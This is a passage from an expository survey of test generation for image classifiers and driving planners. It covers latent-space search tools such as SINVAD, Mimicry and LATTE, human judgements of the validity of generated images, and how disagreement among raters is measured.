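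Clamping removes the most extreme vectors, but it limits each number separately. In a latent space of 100 numbers, a typical random vector has a length of about 10. Clamping still allows a vector with the value 3 in every position, which has a length of 30 and is unlike the vectors used in training.

The initial step size strongly affected the results. With the smaller of two settings, the search changed the classifier's answer for only 4 of 99 starting digits from a variational autoencoder and 8 of 99 from a generative adversarial network. With a step ten times as long, it changed the answer for all 99 digits from the autoencoder and 96 of 99 from the adversarial network. Even a tiny improvement resets δ, which probably kept the searches with the smaller setting close to where they began.

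Speed depends mainly on the generator. A search that uses all 250 rounds generates 6,250 images. For photograph-like images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, the adversarial network took about 0.02 seconds per image and the diffusion model about 1.9. A full search would take about two minutes with the adversarial network and more than three hours with the diffusion model. The diffusion model often needed fewer rounds (84 on average for pictures of pizza at the small step, compared with 173), but this reduced the search time far too little to make up for its slower image generation.

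The search stops at the first negative fitness, so most of its results lie just across the boundary, like the image at −0.03. The search is not designed to find confident errors like version F. It also counts every changed answer as a failure of the classifier, although people gave many of the images a different label from the original.

### Searching for the boundary itself

Some tools look for images on which the classifier is as undecided as possible. *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2024) describes SINVAD, which searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder. Its simplest method, hill climbing, changes one number in the latent vector by a random amount and keeps the change if the objective improves. The developers used it to find images that produced a chosen level of unusual activity inside the classifier. Measuring that activity requires access to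 the classifier's internals.

For boundary cases they use a genetic algorithm with a different objective, which the search again makes as low as possible:

fitness = infinity, if the classifier's answer has not changed

fitness = latent distance from the starting image, if it has changed

The search begins with large random changes to the starting vector. When one of them crosses the boundary and changes the classifier's answer, the algorithm works back towards the start to find the nearest image with a different answer, partly by resetting randomly chosen numbers to their original values. It needs only the classifier's answers, not its scores. But if none of the variants changes the answer, they all have the same infinite fitness, so fitness can't guide the search.

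SINVAD generates images close to the classifier's decision boundary. For digits, the classifier's two highest confidences differed by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.996 for ordinary test images. For ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, the average difference was 0.04, compared with 0.20 for ordinary images.

Kang and colleagues then tested whether these images were also confusing to people. They started from 100 real images each of digits and letters. For each one they made a SINVAD image and two images with pixel-based adversarial attacks, all on the same classifier's boundary between the same two classes. About 300 people per dataset rated how much each image resembled each of the two classes, on a scale from 1 to 5. The confusion score is:

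confusion = 5 − |rating for one class − rating for the other|

An image rated 5 for "7" and 1 for "9" scores 1, and an image rated 3 for both scores 5. In each group of four (the real image, the SINVAD image and the two attacks), the SINVAD image was the most confusing 55% of the time for digits and 58% for letters, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

An unrecognisable smudge would also get a high confusion score, because it resembles neither class. To check for this, the researchers also added the two ratings together, and the totals for SINVAD images were about the same as for real ones. Images near the classifier's boundary are thus more often confusing to people when the search is done in latent space than in pixel space. The link is loose, however, because in more than 40% of the groups another image was more confusing than the SINVAD one, and sometimes it was the untouched original.

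Testers can use the number of successful searches to find pairs of classes that a model separates poorly, without examining individual images. Kang and colleagues counted how often SINVAD could turn an image of one class into one that the classifier assigned to a particular other class. They then retrained classifiers on data in which they had deliberately mixed up the labels of certain pairs, such as 0 and 1. When they mislabelled at most 10% of the data, the search's success rate correlated more strongly with the amount of mislabelling (0.88) than the ordinary test error did (0.53).

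*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) presents Mimicry, a tool that selects a rival class before the search starts. If a classifier gives an image a confidence of 0.70 for "5" and 0.20 for "6", the rival class is "6". Mimicry generates an example of a 6 and blends it into the 5 until the classifier gives the two classes about equal confidence. The rival can change during the search if another class turns out to be closer.

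The blending uses a feature of StyleGAN, which feeds the latent vector w into each of its layers separately. The early layers control shape and viewpoint, the middle ones texture and finer structure, and the last ones mainly colour. Mimicry gives each layer its own weight κ:

w′ = κ · w(original) + (1 − κ) · w(rival)

With κ at 1 in the early layers and 0 in the last ones, a blue car would keep its shape and take on the colour of a white truck. An optimizer adjusts the weights to make this quantity small:

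imbalance = |confidence in original − confidence in rival| ÷ (confidence in original + confidence in rival)

For confidences of 0.70 and 0.20, the result is 0.50 ÷ 0.90, or 0.56. For 0.45 and 0.48, it is 0.03 ÷ 0.93, or 0.03, and a perfect tie gives zero. Unlike the margin, this quantity cannot be negative, so the search does not favour wrong answers over right ones. A further objective favours combinations of weights that the search has not tried.

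Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with SINVAD on five datasets of increasing complexity. They used only ten ImageNet classes, all fish or birds. SINVAD did fairly well on simple images, but it tended to blur complex ones without changing what they showed. In 59% of SINVAD's ImageNet results, compared with 7% of Mimicry's, the original class was no longer among the classifier's top two answers, so the image no longer tested the boundary that the tester chose.

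About 20 people also viewed ten images from each tool and dataset, and selected every class they recognised or answered that none applied. The last two columns of the table below cover only Mimicry's images.

| Dataset | Recognisable, Mimicry | Recognisable, SINVAD | Original class | Rival class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97% | 79% | 46% | 42% |
| Clothing | 94% | 76% | 42% | 28% |
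| House numbers | 87% | 67% | 24% | 33% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 80% | 59% | 47% | 9% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 71% | 71% | 19% | 6% |

For handwritten digits, people chose the original and rival classes almost equally often, so their answers across the ten images were split much like the classifier's. For the small photographs, they chose the original class five times as often as the rival, although the classifier was close to a tie. For ImageNet, they recognised some class in 71% of cases but the original or the rival in only 25%. Three of the ten ImageNet classes were sharks and two were rays, which most people would struggle to tell apart even in good photographs. The sample was also very small, at ten images per dataset.

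### Searching with gradients

The searches described so far try changes and check the results. A tester with full access to the decision model can instead calculate in advance which changes will help. The gradient gives how much a small increase in each latent number would raise or lower the objective. One backward pass through the classifier and the generator computes the gradient for all the latent numbers at once.

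*Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search* applies latent-space search to classifiers of German traffic signs. Its generator is a conditional variational autoencoder, which receives the class as a separate input, so the 16 latent numbers only have to describe features such as brightness, blur and size. In principle, the tester can vary these numbers without changing which sign the image shows.

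The search draws a random latent vector z and looks for a change δ that raises the classifier's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is for the chosen class. In each of 20 rounds it updates the change:

δ ← δ + 0.05 · sign(gradient of the loss)

In each round, the search moves each of the 16 numbers by 0.05 in whichever direction makes the classifier do worse, then cuts any total change beyond 0.5 in either direction back to that limit. A number that always moves the same way reaches the limit after ten rounds, which helps to explain why going from 20 rounds to 40 raised the failure rate only from 76% to 78%.

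Speth and colleagues generated 86,000 images in about seven minutes, or roughly 5 milliseconds each. The classifier misclassified 76% of them, compared with 8% of images from random latent vectors. For a more accurate classifier, the figures were 44% and 1.7%. Error rates were lowest for distinctive signs, at 2.6% for "No Entry" and 16% for "Stop", and reached 99.9% for the bicycle crossing sign.

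These percentages depend heavily on the settings. When the researchers doubled the permitted change from 0.5 to 1.0 and allowed 40 rounds, the failure rate rose to 97%. Even without any search, drawing the random vectors from a range twice as wide raised the failure rate from 8% to 33%. The researchers note that vectors so far from the centre can produce unrealistic images. They treat the class given to the generator as the correct answer and use no human raters, so some failures may be pictures that nobody could identify.

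To check whether the search could find a known fault, the researchers trained a classifier on data in which signs with bright surroundings often had wrong labels. For one type of sign, about 1,200 of 2,000 searched images had bright surroundings, only modestly more than the 1,000 of 2,000 random ones. Grouping the failures by their latent vectors was more informative. For another faulty classifier, one large group lay close to the average latent vector of signs with bright surroundings, and the sound classifier had no such group.

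The method can reveal a classifier's faults only on images that the autoencoder can generate. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the autoencoder produced only blurred images, so the researchers could not test a classifier.

Gradients can also steer a diffusion model while it is producing an image. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* introduced this technique, called classifier guidance. At each denoising step, the generator proposes a slightly cleaner image, and the gradient of a classifier's confidence shifts that proposal towards a chosen class c:

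shifted proposal = μ + s · Σ · gradient of log p(c | x)

Here x is the partly denoised image, μ is the generator's proposal, Σ is its uncertainty about that proposal, and s sets the strength of the steering. The classifier has no influence when s is zero, and as s grows, the image contains more of the features the classifier associates with class c. The starting noise stays the same, so this search changes the path from the noise to the image instead of looking for a better latent vector.

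Classifier guidance was a way to make more recognisable pictures of a chosen class, which creates a difficulty for testers. Suppose a tester starts with an image of a cat and steers it towards "dog". If this works as intended, the result is a good picture of a dog. The classifier's answer has changed, but so would a person's, as in version B of the digit. A useful test also needs something that steers the image back towards "cat", such as a text description of a cat. Even then, people have to judge whether the result shows a cat or a dog.

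For most of the process the image is largely noise, and an ordinary classifier gives meaningless answers on noise. The technique originally used a classifier trained on noisy images. A tester cannot retrain the decision model under test, but can estimate the finished image at each step and apply the model to that estimate.

Maryam and colleagues avoid this problem because their genetic algorithm only changes the diffusion model's starting noise. Their "guidance scale" controls how strictly the image follows the text description and does not involve the classifier under test.

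### One step towards another class

*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, June 2026) presents LATTE, a tool that generates test images without a search. LATTE starts from a real image and picks a random example of another class, called the anchor. It converts both into latent vectors, moves the starting image's vector three tenths of the way to the anchor's, and turns the result back into an image. It repeats this with thousands of anchors.

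Before producing the image, LATTE replaces each part of the new latent vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list that the generator learned in training, which reduces the risk of a broken image. LATTE doesn't use the decision model until the images are finished, so it can produce them in large batches.

The researchers counted a failure whenever the classifier's answer differed from its answer for the starting image. With the same number of test images for each tool, LATTE recorded 2,982 failures for one digit classifier, Mimicry 2,451 and SINVAD 322. For one ImageNet classifier, LATTE recorded 6,284, Mimicry 5,429 and SINVAD 815. LATTE changed the classifier's answer at least once for every starting image, Mimicry for 98% to 99% of them, and SINVAD for 29% to 44%. LATTE was also the fastest. It took about 9 seconds for 10,000 digit images, while Mimicry took nearly 40.

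The ranking is more reliable than the counts. For one digit classifier, the paper reports 2,875 failures in the main comparison but more than 4,300 in a later experiment with the same step length.

A changed answer is also weak evidence of an error here. In the face study, faces a quarter of the way to another person had a same-person rate of only 59%, and LATTE moves images slightly farther than that. The result may differ for digits and photographs, but Duan and colleagues did not ask people to judge them. They instead used DINOv2, a general image network, to measure how far each test image had moved from its starting image, and LATTE's images had moved the least. They describe the changed answers as signs of instability, not definite mistakes.

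Encoding a picture into latent space and decoding it again can also change a classifier's answer. When Kang and colleagues did this to small ImageNet pictures without altering their latent codes, a classifier's accuracy fell from 67.4% to 59.5%.

### What each search costs and misses

The number of failures alone is a poor guide to choosing a tool. In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) tested SINVAD and three other tools on images of different sizes. On full-size ImageNet pictures, SINVAD had a failure rate of 100%, by far the highest in the comparison. But its autoencoder could not handle such large images and produced invalid ones, some of them plain black, which any classifier would fail on.

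The table lists what each search needs from the decision model. The compute figures come from different computers and measure different things, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Search | Objective | Needs | Cost | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | Lower distance from the base | Scores | About 2,200 images per search | False rejections |
| Genetic search | Margin below zero | Scores | Up to 6,250 images per search | Confident errors |
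| SINVAD's boundary search | Smallest latent change that alters the answer | Answers | 3 to 8 seconds per 15,000 predictions | Images whose answer is hard to change |
| Mimicry | Tie between two classes | Scores | 77 to 413 seconds per 15,000 predictions | Errors far from the boundary |
| Gradient search | Higher loss for a given class | Gradients | About 5 milliseconds per image | Faults that the autoencoder cannot depict |
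| Guided diffusion | Higher confidence in a chosen class | Gradients | One gradient per denoising step | Images that the generator considers unlikely |
| LATTE | None (fixed step) | Answers | 8 to 54 seconds per 10,000 images | Failures that need a longer or different step |

Gradient search is the most efficient way to target a particular error, but it requires the model's weights, which usually only the developer has. An outside tester can run the same search on a substitute model and hope the results transfer, as they partly did in the face study. SINVAD's boundary search and LATTE would in principle still work on a phone that reports only "unlocked" or "locked", though the phone might block further attempts after the first few.

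None of these methods searches for version C, the digit that people read as a 9 but the classifier still labels 4. For such an image, the classifier's margin is high, its answer has not changed, and its confidences are far from a tie. CMA-ES comes closest because it starts from a face that people can tell apart from the base and tries to make the model accept it.

### Why searches seldom use people's answers

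The obvious way to find disagreement with people is to use the disagreement itself as the search objective, but nobody can rate an image before it exists. The same obstacle ruled out a search for false rejections in the face study.

Having people rate the images during the search would be slow and expensive. Mecke and colleagues paid each participant £2.25 for 112 pairs, or £225 for the whole study. They ran three searches for each of the 40 faces. If every search tested 2,200 faces and ten people rated each one at the same rate of pay, the ratings would cost about £440 per search and £53,000 in total. Each search would also have to stop 100 times while people rated the images.

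Small groups of raters would often mislead the search as well. Suppose 80% of all people would accept one face as the base and 70% would accept another. With ten raters each, the second face will get at least as many votes as the first about 40% of the time. A search that moves in small steps depends on comparisons like this one.

People have taken part in latent-space searches before. *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* mentions that Bontrager and colleagues combined CMA-ES with a trained image generator for interactive evolution, in which a person judges the images in each round and the algorithm uses those judgements to produce new ones. This suits a search for a picture that one person likes, but measuring disagreement requires a group of people and a decision model to judge every image.

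The newer tools involve people later or not at all. Maryam et al. and Weißl et al. asked people about the finished images, while Speth et al. and Duan et al. relied on labels or automatic measures. Weißl et al. suggest using language models as additional judges for complex images, where their human raters had the most trouble.

Training a model to predict people's answers, and using its predictions in the search, would take fewer resources. To find false rejections, the search could raise the Dlib distance above 0.6 while keeping the predicted share of "same person" answers above 80%. The 11,200 ratings from the face study are already available for training.

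In the same study, however, LPIPS, the general measure of perceptual distance, predicted people's answers well except for the optimized faces, the only ones produced by a search. A search drives images into regions where a predictor had few training examples and favours images on which the predictor errs in the desired direction. Many of the apparent disagreements it finds could therefore be the predictor's mistakes.

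A tester could reduce this problem by searching with the predictor, having people rate the images it found, and retraining the predictor on their ratings before searching again. People would then rate a few large batches instead of every image, and their ratings would correct the predictor on the images that had misled it.

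## Whether people can still judge what the search produces

People can check a model's answer only if they can tell what the image shows. A search that counts every changed answer as a failure includes smears and blots, because a classifier has to give some answer to them. It also includes images that have turned into something else, where the classifier's new answer is right. Some testers therefore ask people about the finished images, and their answers often reduce the number of failures by more than half.

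### Validity, realism and label preservation

Ordinary programs can reject bad input. For example, a square-root function can raise an error when it receives a negative number. But an image classifier accepts any picture of the right size, so an animal classifier names some animal even when the picture shows a car. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, therefore define an input as valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it one of the task's labels.

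Realism is a separate test. Riccio and Tonella give the example of a digitally altered dog that looks nothing like a photograph but is still clearly an animal. Label preservation is also separate, since a search can turn one readable digit into another. The table applies all three tests to invented results from a digit classifier and an animal classifier.

| Starting image | Image after the search | Valid? | Realistic? | Label kept? |
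|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | The same dog in evening light | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dog | A dog with blue fur and flat, cartoon-like shading | Yes | No | Yes |
| 9 | A neat 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 9 | A blot | No | No | No |
| Dog | A convincing photograph of a car | No | Yes | No |

Only the cases in the first two rows can show that the classifier is wrong about a dog, and testers disagree about whether the second is a valid test. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, say that a cartoon-like image is arguably not valid even if people can identify the object. They have people rate separately whether an image is realistic and whether it still matches its label, so readers can apply either standard. People can still label the blue dog, so a tester can compare their answer with the model's. But an error on it may matter little for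 a system that only receives photographs.

In the face study, label preservation corresponds to the same-person rate. The survey gave raters no way to mark a face as distorted, so a rater who saw one would probably have answered "different people". If Dlib accepted the pair, the result would have looked like a false acceptance.

### The oracle problem

A tester needs to know the right answer before calling another answer wrong. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) defines an error as a deviation from the expected result, and notes that collecting correct labels is expensive and slow. Unlike a photograph in a test set, a newly generated image doesn't come with a label. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is whatever supplies the right answer.

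Most tools start from an image with a known label, change it slightly, and assume the label still applies. That assumption is safe for the invisible noise in an adversarial example, but not for a step through latent space that visibly changes the image.

Assuming that an altered image keeps its original label can turn correct answers into reported errors. Suppose a search starts from 100 images of a 9 and alters each one until the classifier answers "4". If people also see a 4 in 60 of the results, the classifier has made at most 40 errors. A developer who retrained it on all 100 images with the label "9" would be using 60 wrong labels.

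### Five generators and 220 assessors

Riccio and Tonella checked the assumption on five tools. Two of them change pixels directly: DeepXplore adds patches or changes the brightness, and DLFuzz adds faint noise. SINVAD changes the latent vector, and Feature Perturbations changes the activity of a generator's early layers. DeepJanus converts a digit into a line drawing, shifts the points that control the lines, and redraws it.

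Each tool produced 100 misclassified images from handwritten 5s and 100 from 5s in photographs of house numbers. All except DeepJanus also produced 20 from pictures of pizza. The researchers recruited 220 assessors through a crowdsourcing website, and two of them judged each image. For digits, assessors chose a number from 0 to 9 or answered that the image was not a digit. For pizza, they chose between pizza, the classifier's answer, some other object and no object at all.

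In each cell below, the first figure is the share of images that people found valid. The second is the share of those valid images that kept their label.

| Tool | What it changes | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| SINVAD | Latent vector | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
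| Feature Perturbations | Generator's early layers | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | Line drawing | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | not tested |

The two tools that use generative models nearly always produced a recognisable handwritten digit, but only a little over half of these digits were still 5s. The share was lowest for SINVAD's house numbers, where both assessors accepted 67 images as digits but only about six of those were still 5s. In the other 61 or so, the classifier correctly stopped labelling the image a 5, although its new label may have been wrong.

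Some of the loss on house numbers may occur because the photographs are small, blurred and sometimes include neighbouring digits. Even DLFuzz, which makes only slight changes, kept the label in just half of its valid house numbers. The pizza results for SINVAD rest on very few images, since the assessors agreed on only ten of the 20 and found six of those valid. Riccio and Tonella suspect that SINVAD did badly on complex images because, unlike Feature Perturbations, it does not keep the generator's values within the range seen in training.

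Asking people takes time, so the researchers also tried two automatic checks, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both train a variational autoencoder on the same images as the classifier and have it rebuild each new image. The autoencoder copies familiar images well, so a poor copy suggests that the new image is unlike the training images. To set the limit for rejecting an image, DAIV needs a set of unrelated images, such as pictures of clothing when the task is to read digits. SelfOracle sets its limit so that it would reject only 0.01% of the training images.

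The checks passed 84% of the generated images and agreed with the assessors 78% of the time, both averaged over the two checks and the three kinds of image. Riccio and Tonella describe this as a good match. However, the assessors judged 88% of the images valid, averaged in the same way, so a check that passed every image would have agreed with them more often.

SelfOracle rejected only 29 of the 95 images that both assessors found invalid. All 29 were house numbers drawn by DeepJanus, and SelfOracle also rejected 46 other DeepJanus house numbers that people could read. These checks measure how closely an image resembles the training images. DeepJanus draws house numbers in black and white, unlike the training photographs, so SelfOracle rejected nearly all of them. A meaningless jumble of realistic textures can pass, as some of SINVAD's pizzas did. Neither check uses the label, so a neat 4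 that began as a 9 also passes.

### From changed answers to confirmed errors

Maryam and colleagues used only people to judge the results of their genetic search. They recruited 364 assessors, and again two judged each image. They ran the same search on three types of generator, so the counts show how much of a tool's apparent success people confirm.

One experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with an adversarial network as the generator. The researchers generated 100 starting images and dropped 31 that the classifier already got wrong. At the larger of the two step sizes, the search changed the classifier's answer for all 69 that remained. Both assessors recognised one of the ten classes in 22 of the resulting images, but they still saw the class of the starting image in only five. People therefore confirmed a classifier error in only 7% of the cases counted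 as successes for the search.

Starting from 73 pictures of pizza made by a diffusion model, the search changed the AI's answer every time. People found all 73 results valid, and 63 were still pizzas.

For each task at the larger step size, the table lists the number of images on which the classifier changed its answer, then how many of those images people found valid, and then how many of the valid ones kept their label.

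| Task | Variational autoencoder | Adversarial network | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99 → 73 → 36 | 96 → 67 → 42 | 87 → 35 → 12 |
| House numbers | 66 → 26 → 8 | 83 → 30 → 15 | 95 → 22 → 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 → 12 → 4 | 69 → 22 → 5 | 87 → 54 → 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14 → 14 → 9 | 85 → 71 → 23 | 87 → 82 → 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25 → 20 → 15 | 99 → 86 → 44 | 73 → 73 → 63 |

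Altogether, the classifiers changed their answers on 1,104 images. People found 687 of these valid, and 363, about a third of the total, kept their label.

Human judgement also changes the ranking of the generators. On house numbers with the larger step, the diffusion model produced the most changed answers (95) but the fewest confirmed errors (4). With the smaller step, it produced 66 changed answers and 15 confirmed errors. A tester who counted only changed answers would have chosen the larger step and found about a quarter as many confirmed errors. On CIFAR-10, however, the larger step raised the diffusion model's confirmed errors from 29 to 37, and Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps generally make images less valid or less likely to keep their label.

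These results also matter for generators that receive the class as a separate input. Speth and colleagues used such a generator to make traffic signs and treated the requested class as the correct answer. Maryam and colleagues' adversarial networks also received the class separately, while their diffusion models received it in a text description. Yet people saw the requested class in only five of the adversarial networks' 22 valid CIFAR-10 images, and in 15 of their 30 valid house-number images. The traffic-sign search limited its changes more tightly, so a larger share of its images may still show the requested class, but nobody has checked them with human raters.

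### What two assessors can settle

An image counts as valid only if both assessors assign it some class, so an image that one reads as a 9 and the other as no digit at all is invalid. If one sees a 9 and the other a 4, the image apparently counts as valid but presumably not as having kept its label. The final number excludes both kinds of image, although a face or digit that people disagree about may be just what the tester was looking for. Of the 69 CIFAR-10 images, 47 failed the validity test, but the published table does not separate those that both assessors rejected from those that only one rejected.

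Two people are also too few to classify a single image reliably. If 80% of people would read an image as a 9, two randomly chosen assessors will both do so only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so the image has a 36% chance of being excluded. An image that only half of people would read as a 9 still has a 25% chance of being kept.

The two studies' percentages are hard to compare because they treat images that split the assessors differently. If two assessors both accept 60 of 100 images, both reject 10 and split on 30, Riccio and Tonella would remove the split images and report 60 out of 70, or 86% valid. Maryam and colleagues would leave them in the total and report 60%. The difference is largest where assessors disagree most, as with the house numbers in the earlier study, where they split on about a quarter to a third of the images.

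Weissl and colleagues' newer survey design lets assessors answer "Unsure" when asked whether an image has kept its label, which reveals some of these cases. The share of "Unsure" answers is a separate ambiguity score. The researchers treat a high score as a defect because it may mean that the images make no sense to anyone.

### Staying close to the average image

A tester can also try to prevent invalid images instead of removing them afterwards, for example by using truncation, which pulls latent vectors towards their average. The pull grows stronger as ψ falls below 1. If one number in a latent vector is 1.2 and its average is 0.2, setting ψ to 0.6 changes it to 0.2 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.8.

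Merabishvili and colleagues tested how truncation affects people's judgements of the results. At each of six values of ψ, they blended a rival class into the truncated images, much as Mimicry does, until the classifier's prediction changed. Two assessors judged 25 results per setting. They saw each image with the name of its original class and answered yes or no to whether it was a valid example of that class. They settled disagreements by discussion.

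This single question covers both validity and label preservation, since a clear 4 that began as a 9 is not a valid example of a 9. Seeing the class name may also have made the assessors more likely to accept an image than if they had picked a label from a list.

In the table, diversity is the average LPIPS distance between accepted images, so a higher number means more varied images.

| ψ | Digits accepted (of 25) | Diversity | CIFAR-10 images accepted (of 25) | Diversity |
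|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no truncation) | 11 | 0.194 | 13 | 0.424 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 0.224 | 13 | 0.404 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 0.215 | 16 | 0.400 |
| 0.7 | 14 | 0.190 | 15 | 0.406 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 0.152 | 17 | 0.383 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 0.143 | 16 | 0.338 |

For handwritten digits, people accepted 44% of images without truncation and 80% with truncation at 0.6, while diversity fell by about a fifth. That increase is just nine images, and 0.6 beat 0.5 by three. On CIFAR-10, the best setting gained only four images, which could easily be chance. For pictures of clothing, people accepted 23 of 25 even without truncation, so there was little left to improve.

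The researchers started from 455 latent vectors, and automatic screening and the search itself removed all but those 25. So the 80% also doesn't measure the share of all generated images that people would accept.

On digits, a variant that lowers ψ separately for each starting vector, and only as far as necessary, needed about 11 starting vectors per accepted image (161 for 15 images), compared with 23 at a fixed ψ of 0.6. Its accepted images were also the most diverse, at 0.252.

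Truncation can also serve as the search. In another experiment, the researchers lowered ψ, without any blending, until the classifier changed its answer. The assessors found one image unacceptable at ψ = 1, although the classifier gave it the intended label. At ψ = 0.55 the image was an acceptable digit, but the classifier got it wrong.

In the face study, Mecke and colleagues use "truncation" in a different sense. Their "truncation factor of 0.3" was the Dlib distance below which the search stopped. It did not pull any latent vector towards the average.

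### A substitute for human judgement in driving

Tests of self-driving cars don't need raters to judge whether a car should have hit another vehicle. But a search for crashes will also find some that no driver could have avoided, for example because several cars closed in at once. Like the blot, these crashes provide no information about the quality of the car's decisions.

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) presents STRIVE, a tool that removes such cases automatically. STRIVE tests a planner, the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's path once the positions of other vehicles are known. The generator is a variational autoencoder trained on recorded traffic. It takes a map and two seconds of recorded motion, gives each vehicle its own latent vector, and turns these vectors into paths for the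 next six seconds.

The search starts from a real traffic scene and adjusts the latent vectors of all the other vehicles to make this sum as low as possible:

objective = distance to the planner's car + implausible driving + departure from the recorded scene + other collisions

The first term gives most weight to the vehicle and moment of closest approach, so the tester does not have to choose an attacker in advance. The search uses gradients, which it cannot get from a planner whose workings are secret. STRIVE therefore keeps an imitation of the planner inside the traffic model and repeatedly refits it to the real planner's path.

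Realism and failure conflict here too. The recorded traffic contains no collisions, and Rempe and colleagues found it difficult to produce a crash while the penalty on implausible driving was large. They therefore nearly removed the penalty for the vehicle about to cause the crash. A separate model of how vehicles steer and accelerate keeps that vehicle's motion physically possible.

After a crash, STRIVE runs a second search. It holds the other vehicles to their paths and looks for a latent vector that makes the planner's own car avoid every collision while still driving plausibly. The scenario stays in the test set only if the search finds one.

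The researchers tried this on two planners. One followed fixed rules and updated its path five times a second. It crashed in 1.2% of the original scenes and 27.4% of the altered ones, and the second search found an escape from 86.8% of the crashes in altered scenes, or about 24 usable scenarios for every 100 scenes searched. The other planner replayed a recorded drive and could not react. It crashed in 43.7% of the altered scenes, and the search found an escape from 82.4% of those crashes. Crashes from behind were the least likely to have an escape, since the following driver was often to blame.

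The scenarios also exposed a real limitation of the rule-based planner, which could not change lanes. Most of the head-on crashes and crashes from behind happened whatever settings the researchers gave it.

An escape path does not by itself show that the tested car could have avoided the danger, because the second search uses the other vehicles' future movements. The path can start braking before the car ahead shows any sign of slowing down. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by requiring the escape path to follow the car's original course until the danger becomes observable and a reaction time of 0.6 seconds has passed. Braking by a car ahead counts as observable if the car slows by more than 2 metres per second every second, for at least 0.4 seconds. If this braking begins one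 second into the scenario, the escape path may not leave the original course until 1.6 seconds. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the tested car travels another nine metres in those 0.6 seconds.

Even then, the search has access to the other car's movements after that point. Zeng and colleagues therefore also test whether a fixed braking response, which doesn't use that information, would have avoided the crash.

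*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses a simpler rule that requires no second search. A crash counts as avoidable if, at any moment checked in the last two seconds before it, the car had at least five metres of free space to the side or enough clear road ahead to stop. The stopping distance for a speed v in metres per second is:

stopping distance = v² ÷ (2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres

At 15 metres per second, the formula gives 18.8 metres. It does not include reaction time, and 0.6 seconds would add nine metres. *Teach-to-Crash* treats an avoidable crash as only weak evidence of a fault that developers could correct.

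Other recent papers use different standards. *SaFeR* (2026) keeps a scenario if a car under ideal control could in theory have avoided the crash. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) keeps only crashes attributable to the tested system and excludes those that no reasonable driving could have prevented. These standards can conflict. When a careless driver runs into a car from behind, the car in front might have escaped by accelerating through a gap, but few people would call its failure to do so a mistake. A computer can search for the gap, but what counts as reasonable driving still depends on human judgement or on traffic rules people have written.

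## When people disagree with each other

Human judgement is an easy standard to apply when all raters agree. But suppose six of ten raters say two faces show the same person, four disagree, and the decision model rejects the pair. A majority vote counts this as an error, even though four raters gave the same answer as the model.

The vote could easily have gone differently. If 60% of all people would say the pair shows the same person, a panel of ten would agree with that majority 63% of the time, tie 20% of the time, and reach the opposite majority 17% of the time. With the opposite majority, the same decision by the model would count as correct.

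### Measuring a split

The majority answer hides how close the vote was. The share of raters who gave each answer, such as the same-person rate, keeps that information. Entropy condenses the shares into one number, which helps when there are more than two possible answers:

entropy = −(p₁ · log₂ p₁ + p₂ · log₂ p₂ + …)

Each p is the share of raters who gave one of the answers, and an answer that nobody gave adds nothing. For ten raters:

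10 to 0: −(1 × log₂ 1) = 0

9 to 1: −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47

5 to 5: −(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1

The 6 to 4 split has an entropy of 0.97, almost as high as for a tie. Entropy doesn't show which answer more people chose, so a tester also needs the share who chose each one.

Some researchers, including Singh and Pakrashi (2026) in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, divide the entropy by its highest possible value. On that scale, an even split between two digits scores only 0.30 when raters can choose from ten, so entropies from tasks with different numbers of answers are hard to compare. Small panels also miss rare opinions. If 10% of all people would dissent, ten raters will still agree unanimously 35% of the time, giving a measured entropy of zero.

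### The noise ceiling

A model that gives one answer per case cannot agree with everyone when people are split. On the 6 to 4 pair, it can match at most 60% of the raters, by giving the majority's answer. The model that rejected the pair matches 40%. On a unanimous pair, these figures would be 100% and 0%, so contradicting the majority lowers agreement much more there. The noise ceiling is the highest agreement such a model can reach, averaged over all the cases.

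*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) estimated the ceiling on how accurately individual people's answers can be predicted for 1,008 generated images. Ten people chose between two labels for each image. Predicting each person's answer from the majority of the other nine gave a low estimate of 85.9%. Using the majority of all ten, including the person whose answer was being predicted, gave a high estimate of 88.1%.

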